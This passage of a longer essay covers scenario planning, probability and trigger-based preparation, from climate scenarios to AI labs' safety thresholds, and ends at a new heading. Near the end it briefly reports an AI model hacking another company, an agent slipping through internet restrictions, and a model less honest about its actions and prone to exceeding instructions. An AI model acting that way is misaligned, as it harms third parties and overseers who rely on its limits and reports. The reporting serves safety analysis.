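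As Schneider had predicted, many users counted scenarios or spread probability evenly over the whole range, according to CCSP. In 2001, for example, climate modellers calculated a probability range for global warming by treating 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. The scenarios' developers had called their six main ones "equally sound" and denied that this meant equally likely, but they did not explain what they meant by it.

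Equal weights are a poor default because they depend on how the writers happened to divide the future. If the finance ministry has three unemployment classes, each gets 33%. If it then splits the worst one into "five to ten points" and "over ten points", the chance of a rise above five points goes up to 50%, even though there is no new evidence about AI or jobs.

The IPCC team's worry about a central estimate was also reasonable, because people do fix on the middle case, though they do so even when scenarios carry no probabilities. The IPCC's 1992 exercise had six scenarios, and nearly all later analyses used only one or two of them, most often IS92a. Some scenario developers now deliberately provide an even number so that there is no middle one to pick. A stated distribution seems a better remedy, since readers can at least see how much probability lies away from the middle.

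Experts can also assign probabilities to scenarios when asked. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and Bosetti, 2019) reports the subjective judgments of experts, who considered some emission scenarios more likely than others.

CCSP finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is one number, such as emissions, and weakest when the scenario is a rich narrative, whose boundaries are vague. The 2000 scenarios began as narratives, but most users ignored the stories and took the emissions figures. Schneider had the better argument for that use. The number of users also matters, because a few officials who work closely with the scenario writers can ask them how seriously to take each case, while thousands of outside users can't.

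### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

For the next generation of scenarios, researchers produced four pathways, again without probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named after its 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100. According to The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better*, carbon dioxide in this pathway almost tripled to 1,135 parts per million by 2100, and the world became about 4.5°C hotter than before industrialisation.

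Many scientists and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which most readers would take to mean the likely result of carrying on as before. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in another journal that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5's. Both statements were true, but the second is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke 2026) quotes two prominent American scientists who were still defending the "business-as-usual" description as "100% accurate" in 2021.

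In April 2026 the committee that designs scenarios for climate modellers dropped emissions that high from its new set. It called them implausible, given the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The highest scenario in the new set leads to about 3.5°C of warming. Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, welcomed the decision but disputed those reasons. He wrote that the old scenarios describe "impossible futures", a stronger claim than the committee's. Donald Trump responded "good riddance", as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck*.

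The label "business as usual" implied that the pathway was likely without anyone having to defend a probability. If the pathway had been given a 10% chance in 2011, researchers could have argued about that figure, and lowering it to 1% in 2026 would have been an ordinary update. A scenario with a 1% chance can still be worth studying, for instance to design a sea wall that has to last a century, but newspaper readers should know how unlikely it is.

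The new set may have the same problem. According to *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), its Medium scenario continues 2025 policies and trends through the century, and the designers say it should not be considered "most likely". But they don't identify a more likely one, so many users will probably treat Medium as the forecast.

Extreme scenarios are especially easy to misread. In 2003 consultants wrote a scenario for a Pentagon planning office in which ocean currents shut down, Europe cools by 6°F by 2020, and food and water shortages drive 400 million people to migrate. It was a deliberate worst case, and the consultants didn't say how unlikely they thought it was. When the report came out in 2004, a British newspaper claimed to have obtained it secretly and used it to attack US climate policy. According to CCSP, such scenarios can be valuable to sophisticated users but are hard to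 explain in a polarised public debate.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

The ministry economist's story about bookkeepers has roughly five steps. A company releases AI that can do the whole job, accounting firms adopt it, they halve their staff instead of taking on more clients, insurers and other offices follow, and most of the displaced workers fail to find other jobs. Suppose each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of

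0.8⁵ = 0.33.

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it has five steps, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happen, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance. A sixth step at 80% would reduce that to 26%. For a five-step scenario to have a 50% chance, each step needs a probability of about 87%.

The class of high-unemployment futures contains this story and many others, so it can't be less likely than the story. In symbols,

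P(story) = P(class) × P(story, given the class),

and the last term is at most 1. This gives planners a useful check. A forecaster who puts the whole class at 25% and also accepts 80% for each of the five steps has contradicted themselves, because 33% is more than 25%.

People often judge a combination of two claims to be more probable than one of the claims alone, which it can never be. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

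Tversky and Kahneman found that people can give a detailed scenario a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. Students who estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people within a year typically answered 2.2%. Others, asked about a California earthquake causing such a flood, typically answered 3.1%. At a forecasting conference in 1982, 115 professional analysts showed the same pattern. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high.

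The forecasting experiments are more relevant to scenarios than the Linda problem is. Critics argue that people given the Linda problem may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", but that kind of misreading is much less likely in the forecasting experiments because no participant saw both descriptions. Scenario writers add causes to make an outcome easier to imagine, which also leads readers to overestimate how likely the outcome is.

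Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When they asked how many out of 100 men instead, 25% did. A scenario writer could ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and estimate how many match the whole scenario, then how many belong to its broader class.

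### Imagining more branches

Considering many scenarios to avoid overconfidence in one can lead people to assign too much probability overall. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a test of this with experts on Canada and Japan, who imagined different futures for each country and judged how probable each future was. The more futures they imagined, the more total probability they assigned, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 1.

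In a made-up example, an expert first gives Canada a 25% chance of breaking up and a 75% chance of staying together. The expert then imagines three routes to a breakup, at 15% each, and three ways of staying together, at 30% each, for a total of 45% + 90% = 135%. Dividing everything by 1.35 brings the total back to 100% but raises the chance of a breakup from 25% to 33%, even though the expert has no new evidence about Canada.

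The effect was worse among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, most needed to open their minds, but the exercise did little for them because they tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theory.

This is a danger for anyone who uses scenarios to produce probabilities, but it doesn't show that scenarios are useless for finding gaps in a plan. It is also easy to detect if planners write down a probability for every class, because they will see that the total is, say, 135%. They may never notice the problem if they only describe six futures as "quite plausible".

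### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

fp21, a think-tank that studies how governments make foreign policy, reviewed over 100 books and articles on methods of anticipating the future. It found strong evidence for training and combining human forecasters, but little beyond anecdote for scenario exercises and related methods. Most evaluations count publications or ask participants whether they found the exercise useful, and consultants who sell these methods wrote some of the research.

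Researchers assessed the planning practices of 70 firms in 2008 and checked their profits in 2015. Firms that did as much planning as their circumstances seemed to require had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for firms that did one level too little or too much. But the firms were not randomly assigned to these groups, so good management might explain both the planning and the profits.

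Controlled experiments on scenarios have produced conflicting results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made management students less influenced by how a problem was worded. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019) found that giving people optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could worsen their demand forecasts and production decisions. In workshops on infrastructure, participants changed their minds about investments according to how useful each one was in the scenario they had discussed. This shows that scenarios influence people, which could be good or bad depending on who chose the scenario.

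There is even less evidence about long-range decisions. Officers in the US Coast Guard credit a 1998 scenario exercise with helping the service adapt quickly after the attacks of September 2001. Participants in a 1997 exercise on New Zealand's health system, interviewed twenty years later, said people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. Both accounts rely on memory and lack a comparison group. Planners can therefore reasonably use scenarios to look for weaknesses, but they have no good evidence that doing so leads to better decisions twenty years ahead.

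### Using short-term forecasts to shift the weights

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose a division of labor. Scenarios are good at raising possibilities but too broad to act on, while forecasts are precise but too narrow. Planners should therefore use scenarios to decide what to ask, and short-term forecasts to judge which scenario is becoming more likely. The method works like this:

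1. Write a few very different long-range scenarios.
2. For each, list events that would be more likely in the next few years if the world were heading that way.
3. Turn these into questions so precise that a genuine clairvoyant could answer without asking what they meant.
4. Have good forecasters give probabilities, and update the weights on the scenarios as the forecasts change and the answers come in.

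Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Questions for which a yes would point towards a triumphant China include whether it would control the disputed island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023.

The arithmetic for the update is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

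The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a sign in one class of scenarios divided by the probability of seeing it in the others. Suppose a class has a 30% probability, so its odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. If a sign appears that is three times as likely in that class as in the others, the new odds are 0.43 × 3 = 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29/2.29, or 56%.

The absence of the sign also changes the probability of the class, but calculating the change requires both likelihoods, not just their ratio. If the sign had a 60% chance of appearing in this class and 20% in the others, its absence had a 40% chance in this class and 80% in the others, a ratio of one half. The probability of the class therefore falls from 30% to 18%. A planner who updates only when a sign appears will gradually favour whichever scenario has the longest list of signs.

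A change in the forecast can also shift the weights before the event. In this example, the sign starts with a 32% chance overall. If forecasters raise that to 50%, the class should rise to

0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 18% = 37%,

provided that their news bears on the class only through the sign. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the method's main advantage over the lists of warning signs that intelligence agencies have used since the 1960s.

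Others have since adopted the idea. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, linked three five-year scenarios to crowd forecasts of near-term measures. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, adds a filter that keeps only the questions whose answers would be most informative. These demonstrations and proposals don't test whether the method improves long-range decisions. Better forecasts may also go unused. According to fp21, a review of the intelligence tournament that Tetlock's team took part in found almost no sign that analysts used even its most accurate forecasts in their reports.

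### When early signs say little

The filter for informative questions matters because a dramatic sign can be nearly useless if it is very unlikely to appear. Suppose Chinese growth above 10% in 2023 had a 5% chance if China was heading for triumph and a 0.5% chance otherwise. With that likelihood ratio of 10, such growth would have raised the triumph scenario's probability from 30% to 81%. Actual growth was about 5%, which should have lowered the probability only from 30% to 29%.

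Signs also tend to overlap. In his EA Global talk, Tetlock presented a list of signs for widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, with likelihood ratios supplied by experts. A humanoid robot finishing an army navigation course by 2020 had a ratio of 2.5, and an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight had a ratio of 2.0. If the signs were independent within each class, seeing both would multiply the odds by five and raise a 30% scenario to 68%. If both reflected the same advance in software, the second would add almost nothing, and the scenario would rise only to about 52%. Tetlock didn't claim the list was correct and said it depended on the experts' accuracy.

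A sign that reveals a lot about the pace of AI progress may reveal little about outcomes in 2046. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear if AI progress is fast this decade as it is otherwise. Seeing it would then raise the probability of fast progress from 30% to 56%. Suppose also that high unemployment in 2046 has a 40% chance after fast progress and a 25% chance otherwise. The sign would then raise the probability of high unemployment only from 29.5% to 33%. Most of what will determine unemployment in 2046, such as regulation and the creation of new jobs, hasn't happened yet, and the sign provides no evidence about it.

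Forecasters may also watch the wrong signs. Another of Tetlock's lists gave signs that AI would disrupt white-collar work by 2040 or 2050. It included a computer beating the world champion at Go in 2016, driverless taxis in Las Vegas by 2018, and the automation of half of US accounting jobs by 2020. Looking back, Tetlock thought the future was coming "more slowly than some people might have thought in 2015". But none of these signs involved language models, whose progress later surprised the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Professional observers have similar trouble. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events would matter historically.

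The likelihood ratios are also long-range judgments, so the method leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Suppose two experts both give a scenario class a 30% probability, but one thinks a sign is 3 times as likely inside the class as outside it and the other thinks it is 1.2 times as likely. If the sign appears, the first expert should raise the probability to 56% and the second to 34%. Forecasters may have to wait until 2046 for any evidence about the ratio, even if they can learn within a year whether they were right about the sign.

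When signs are this weak, the weights should barely move, and a planner who keeps revising them is reacting to noise. Short-term forecasts can still help with short-term decisions. A rise from 10% to 20% in the chance that China seizes Itu Aba would matter to the US Navy immediately, whatever it implied about 2050. For the distant decision, the ministry can use the break-even calculation to check whether any believable set of weights would change the policy. If the probability of the class is between 15% and 60%, and preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, the ministry doesn't need a more precise estimate.

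## Preparing now for if and when the technology arrives

If the finance ministry decides that a better benefits system is worth preparing, it has to choose how much to build now and how much to leave until mass unemployment looks likely. Under an if-and-when plan, it does the slow work now and finishes the job when it sees a sign specified in the plan, called the trigger.

The argument for planning this way has five premises:

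1. Nobody can know the arrival date early enough to schedule the response.
2. The right response depends mainly on the event, and much less on when it happens.
3. Some responses have a long lead time, meaning the time between deciding on a response and having it in place.
4. Preparing costs little compared with being late.
5. A recognisable sign will appear before the event, and somebody will act on it.

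If all five premises hold, planners should prepare now and act when the trigger occurs. People often leave out the premise about the sign, though it has caused AI companies the most trouble.

### Which plans fail if a premise is false

The evidence that nobody can know the timing is strong for AI, where many informed forecasters give 80% intervals that span decades. It is weak for population ageing, because a pension agency already knows roughly how many people will turn 67 in 2046. The agency can schedule its hiring from those numbers, and would only waste time by waiting for a trigger.

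Some plans work whenever the technology arrives, but others depend on the date. An unemployed bookkeeper will need an income in 2030 or in 2045, so a plan for longer benefits would suit either year. Detailed technical rules go out of date more easily. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 US law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. It also describes a 2024 Californian AI bill, which the governor vetoed, that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. When the arrival date is unknown, a plan should therefore settle who may act and for what purpose, and leave technical definitions to somebody who can update them.

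A planner can wait if a response has a short lead time, but many government responses are slow. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers all take years, and that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

The cost of preparing is easy to underestimate because it includes upkeep. Suppose the ministry's new payment system costs $100 million to build and $10 million a year to maintain. After twenty years without mass unemployment, the ministry has spent twice as much on upkeep as on construction. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that the harm from preparing badly is diffuse, unlike the vivid harm that being unprepared would cause. For example, nobody can count the inventions that a premature regulation prevented. If preparation is expensive, a planner might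 do better to accept being somewhat late.

Without a recognisable sign to trigger it, a prepared response starts late or never. Cities get almost no warning of earthquakes, for example, so they enforce building codes all the time. An if-and-when plan works well for sending out rescue teams but would be useless for strengthening buildings.

### How much to finish before any sign

If a response takes *L* to prepare and the first sign appears *W* before the event, the planner must do *L* − *W* of the work before seeing it.

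Suppose the ministry needs a year to pass a law, a year to build the payment system and a year to train staff and enrol people. If the sign appears one year before unemployment rises, the ministry must already have the law and the payment system. If it starts only when the sign appears, the benefits will come two years late.

In practice, the ministry also needs time to confirm the sign and make a decision. The work it must finish beforehand is therefore

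*L* − (*W* − time to confirm − time to decide).

If confirmation takes six months and the decision takes three, only three months of a one-year warning remain. The ministry must then do two years and nine months of a three-year job in advance.

A ministry that plans for the average warning time may not be ready when the technology arrives. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be six months or three years, an average of 21 months. If the ministry leaves 21 months of work until the warning sign appears, it has a 50% chance of finishing 15 months late. To be on time in both cases, it has to do 30 months of work in advance and leave only six months' worth for later.

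With a hazard rate of 3.5% a year, there is a 10% chance that the technology arrives before a three-year response is ready, even if the ministry starts today. If the ministry waits five years, the chance rises to 25%.

The ministry should begin with steps that are slow, cheap and easy to undo, such as passing a law that permits longer benefits. It can wait until after the trigger to pay those benefits, which is the expensive step.

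### False alarms and late alarms

An early trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI causes mass unemployment in 30 of 100 possible futures. A ministry could act when AI reliably does 20%, 40% or 60% of a fixed list of office tasks. In those 30 futures, AI reaches all three levels before mass unemployment, but it also reaches them in some of the other 70.

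Each false alarm costs $2 billion, and each year of lateness costs $8 billion. After the trigger, a prepared ministry needs one more year and an unprepared one needs three. These are the average costs over all 100 futures, leaving out the cost of preparing:

| Trigger | Warning | False alarms | Average cost if prepared | Average cost if unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | 3 years | 35 | $0.70 billion | $0.70 billion |
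| 40% of tasks | 1 year | 14 | $0.28 billion | $5.08 billion |
| 60% of tasks | 3 months | 3 | $1.86 billion | $6.66 billion |

An unprepared ministry has to act on the earliest trigger, which causes a false alarm in half of the futures without mass unemployment. A prepared ministry can wait for better evidence, which cuts its average cost from $700 million to $280 million. If preparing costs more than the $420 million it saves, the ministry should skip it and act on the earliest trigger.

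### Precaution, waiting and robust decision making

An if-and-when planner does part of the work before there is proof that a danger is real, but holds back the costly part. This is easy to confuse with precaution, which means acting before that proof exists. The strictest version of precaution, which Winter and Bullock reject, forbids anything that might threaten public safety until it is proven safe. The opposite of precaution is waiting for certainty before acting.

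Some measures are worthwhile in every scenario and need no trigger. RAND's examples for governments include technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. A trigger is useful only for a response that would be wasteful or harmful if the event never happened.

Suppose that paying longer benefits before anyone needs them costs $1 billion a year. With the same costs for lateness and preparation as before, and no false alarms, the totals are:

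| Plan | Mass unemployment in 5 years | In 15 years | Not within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay longer benefits from today | $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Do nothing until unemployment rises | $24 billion | $24 billion | $0 |
| Prepare, and act on the sign | $0.15 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Prepare, but miss the sign | $8.15 billion | $8.25 billion | $0.3 billion |

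Lempert and colleagues' method, robust decision making, extends this kind of comparison by testing policies in many simulated futures. For each plan and each future, analysts calculate the regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for that future. They look for a plan whose regret stays tolerable across a wide range of futures, even if it is rarely the best. Then they change the plan to address whatever its worst results have in common and run the simulations again.

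In the table, paying from today has a regret of up to $20 billion, doing nothing has nearly $24 billion, and preparing has at most $0.3 billion if the ministry sees the sign. If it misses the sign, paying from today would have been cheaper than preparing, but only if mass unemployment comes within about eight years. The plan's weak point is therefore a missed sign, which the ministry could fix by watching a second sign or by starting small payments on a fixed date.

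Lempert and David Groves published a real example in 2010, about a water agency in southern California. The agency's long-range plan did badly if the climate became drier, imported water fell more than expected and less rain seeped into the ground. The plan did much better if the agency regularly checked its reserves and added supplies when they fell too low, and this approach didn't require people to agree on a climate forecast first.

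The method can reveal a plan's weaknesses only in the futures that analysts simulate. The range of futures they choose also matters, because one extreme future can determine which plan has the lowest maximum regret.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed adaptive pathways for planners who need a series of responses over many decades. The planner works out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and which measures could replace it. The result looks like a metro map, with stations where the planner can switch measures, and it shows which early choices would rule out later ones.

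A dyke that protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 cm will stop being good enough at 50 cm, whether that takes 50 years or 100. The planner can therefore tie the next measure to the sea level and avoid predicting a date. But the work has to begin earlier, at

trigger level = limit − yearly rise × lead time.

If a replacement takes 30 years and the sea rises by 5 mm a year, the trigger is 35 cm. At 10 mm a year, it is 20 cm. The planner still needs a forecast, but only of how fast the sea will rise during those 30 years.

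Choosing a trigger that leaves enough time to respond is harder when a quantity grows exponentially, as some measures of AI do. If a measure doubles every six months and the response takes a year, the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the response takes three years, it has to be set at one sixty-fourth, which may look too low to worry anyone.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, is the best-known plan of this kind. Lead time matters because flood defences can take decades to put in place. The Thames Barrier, which now protects London, came into operation only in 1982, 29 years after a flood killed more than 300 people in England. The planners considered rises in sea level of up to 2.7 metres by 2100, although they judged a rise of about 90 cm more realistic. They listed several routes, from improving the existing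 barrier to building another one downstream, without committing to a new barrier. They also chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes.

The agency reviews the indicators regularly and changes the timing of decisions if necessary. In its 2023 update, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also plans to choose the long-term option by 2040 so that the option can be in place by 2070. That allows 30 years, about as long as the first barrier took.

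One indicator, the number of times the barrier closes each year, has already produced something like a false alarm. More than about 50 closures a year would interfere with maintenance, and the barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. River floods caused most of those closures, not a rising sea, so that winter alone was a poor reason to order a new barrier.

The Thames is a favourable case for if-and-when planning because it has three advantages that AI lacks: the sea rises slowly, anybody can measure the rise, and London's planning doesn't speed it up.

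### If-then commitments for AI

AI companies have written some of the most explicit if-and-when plans. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called such promises if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if they aren't ready.

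Karnofsky's main example is AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would reach the threshold if its advice gave this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The company could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal it.

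People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still accept a commitment to add safeguards once tests detect it. Someone who expects the capability soon also expects the safeguards soon, while someone who expects it late or never expects to pay for little beyond testing.

Testing is difficult because the ideal experiment, asking novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help, is impossible. Companies instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes might or might not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggested starting safeguards before the threshold, when tests show a model getting close.

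Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary promises were unlikely to keep the risks low on their own, and that many of the tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He hoped that governments would turn the versions that worked into regulation.

### What happened to Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic acted on a threshold for the first time in May 2025, turning on stricter safeguards when it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build weapons. Karnofsky (2026), who had by then joined the company to work on the policy, reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months and a randomized trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. One reason, according to Anthropic (2026), is that the studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so trying to confirm a warning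 sign uses up the time it gives to prepare.

Karnofsky believes that without the commitment, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. That work required many busy departments to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal.

The thresholds for more capable models turned out worse. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. A RAND study had found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Building the protection would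 therefore take longer than the warning period, and nobody had done enough of the work in advance.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company kept all its existing safeguards but moved some future ones, including a high level of security, into the recommendations. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

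A more precise threshold hasn't removed the ambiguity. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, AI crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. AI also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration looks likely. METR's central estimate of the pace at Anthropic in November is almost exactly at that doubling, and its plausible range extends well above and below it.

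### What happened to OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk. In April 2025 the company reduced these to two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and moved the risk of AI persuading people out of the framework (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

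In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking. Weeks earlier, one of its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that defines this threshold at the time.

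OpenAI has since paused training again, this time because an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users about its actions than the previous model and more likely to exceed its instructions. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems on both problems.

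This record is better than a cynic might have predicted in February. OpenAI stopped work or held back a model several times in a few months, somewhat to its own disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next models by six weeks. But managers made these decisions case by case, and Anthropic made its decision after removing the commitment that might once have required a pause. The record is evidence that companies will sometimes stop when they are worried, but it is much weaker evidence that a threshold written years earlier will make them stop when they don't want to.

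OpenAI now wants all companies to share the same thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

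### Triggers and preparation for governments

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends different triggers for different policies:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability, before release |
| Research, infrastructure and talent | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for workers | When job losses, wages or productivity visibly change |

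A government can wait for job losses before it pays for more help for workers, but it needs years beforehand to find the money, pass laws and build retraining programmes. Even with this preparation, retraining might be useless if AI automated many office jobs at once, because there might be no comparable jobs for workers to move to.

RAND suggests using concrete signs to prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. It warns against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

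Reassessing when a trigger is met, instead of acting automatically, reduces the damage from a badly chosen trigger, but a government that takes six months to reassess loses six months of warning. One compromise is to make cheap steps automatic, such as more frequent testing or a meeting of ministers within a week, and to leave expensive or irreversible ones to judgment.

Winter and Bullock focus on what governments should do before any trigger. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that its effects are profoundly uncertain, that it will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well. Their proposals include reports from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, more testing, and a reserve of outside experts the government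 could call on in an emergency.

Several of these measures are cheap. An abandoned US reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they argue that governments should spend almost without limit. They think a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth its cost, because it might improve the most important invention in history. That reasoning would justify nearly any measure that might help. It also doesn't help a government choose between measures that compete for the same few experts, and RAND criticises arguments from unequal costs for the same weakness.

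### Can anyone be held to a threshold?

A company that can rewrite its threshold hasn't really bound itself. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and pointed out that the early proposals had included escape clauses that let a company stop complying if a rival without similar safeguards was close to overtaking it. That fairly describes Karnofsky's own writing, but it doesn't help people who relied on what the employees told them.

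Karnofsky's stronger argument is that severe consequences can distort the assessments that trigger them. If a company would have to stop for years after crossing a threshold, its staff will be under constant pressure to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall level of risk, with no automatic penalty for an alarming result. This should make it easier for staff to report honestly, but it also makes the reports easier to ignore.

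Another solution is to have outsiders judge when the threshold has been reached and to set the consequences in law. California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish their safety frameworks. Karnofsky thinks no law yet comes close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. A reader objected that under the EU's code of practice, companies are already supposed to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the companies make that judgment themselves, at least initially, so much of the original problem remains.

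### Can anyone recognise the sign?

When the evidence is unclear, planners can act as soon as they can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic did this in 2025, and OpenAI did in August 2026. The rule is sensible for a company's own safeguards, where a false alarm is tolerable, but it works badly for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and rivals, but "we can't rule it out" proved a weak argument for expensive action by everyone else.

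Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that AI would cross early enough to leave time to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. Planners can instead use several triggers. Weak evidence would set off easy measures that one company or ministry can take alone, and stronger evidence would set off more burdensome measures that need cooperation. But the strong evidence might come only after the harm.

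### Could preparation speed up the race?

Preparing for a technology can also affect when it arrives. Continuous support for AI research and computing, which RAND recommends, may help American competitiveness, but it could also make the technology arrive sooner and leave less time for every other response. A government that treats this spending as preparation should weigh the lost time against the benefits.

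If safety commitments make careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones may take the lead. This is Anthropic's main reason for making its plans less dependent on pausing. Escape clauses address the same problem, but if every company has one, a single company that refuses to comply could release all the others from their commitments. One of Karnofsky's readers also argued that a developer that copies reckless rivals to keep pace with them is no longer careful.

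If one company stops, others will not necessarily follow. Karnofsky expects a pause by Anthropic would make the company look alarmist and encourage its competitors. A company in the lead might also be more persuasive when it proposes that everyone slow down. OpenAI's pauses are a partial test of whether others follow, but Anthropic said its later delay was not a response to any safety incident, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's caution influenced Anthropic's.

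Governments might also misuse what they prepare. Winter and Bullock admit that an agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and that a government could turn emergency powers against its opponents. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their plan and concentrate on information, testing and staff, which are harder to abuse but not enough for every emergency. If an AI system had to be shut down within hours, an agency with excellent information but no power to act would have to wait for somebody else to shut it down.

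## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Preparation takes people and money, and the work that would help most if AI transformed the world in 2029 may be quite different from the work that would help most if it did so in 2045. A foundation, a government or somebody choosing a career therefore has to decide how much effort to put into preparing for each possibility.

### Why not plan for the median date?

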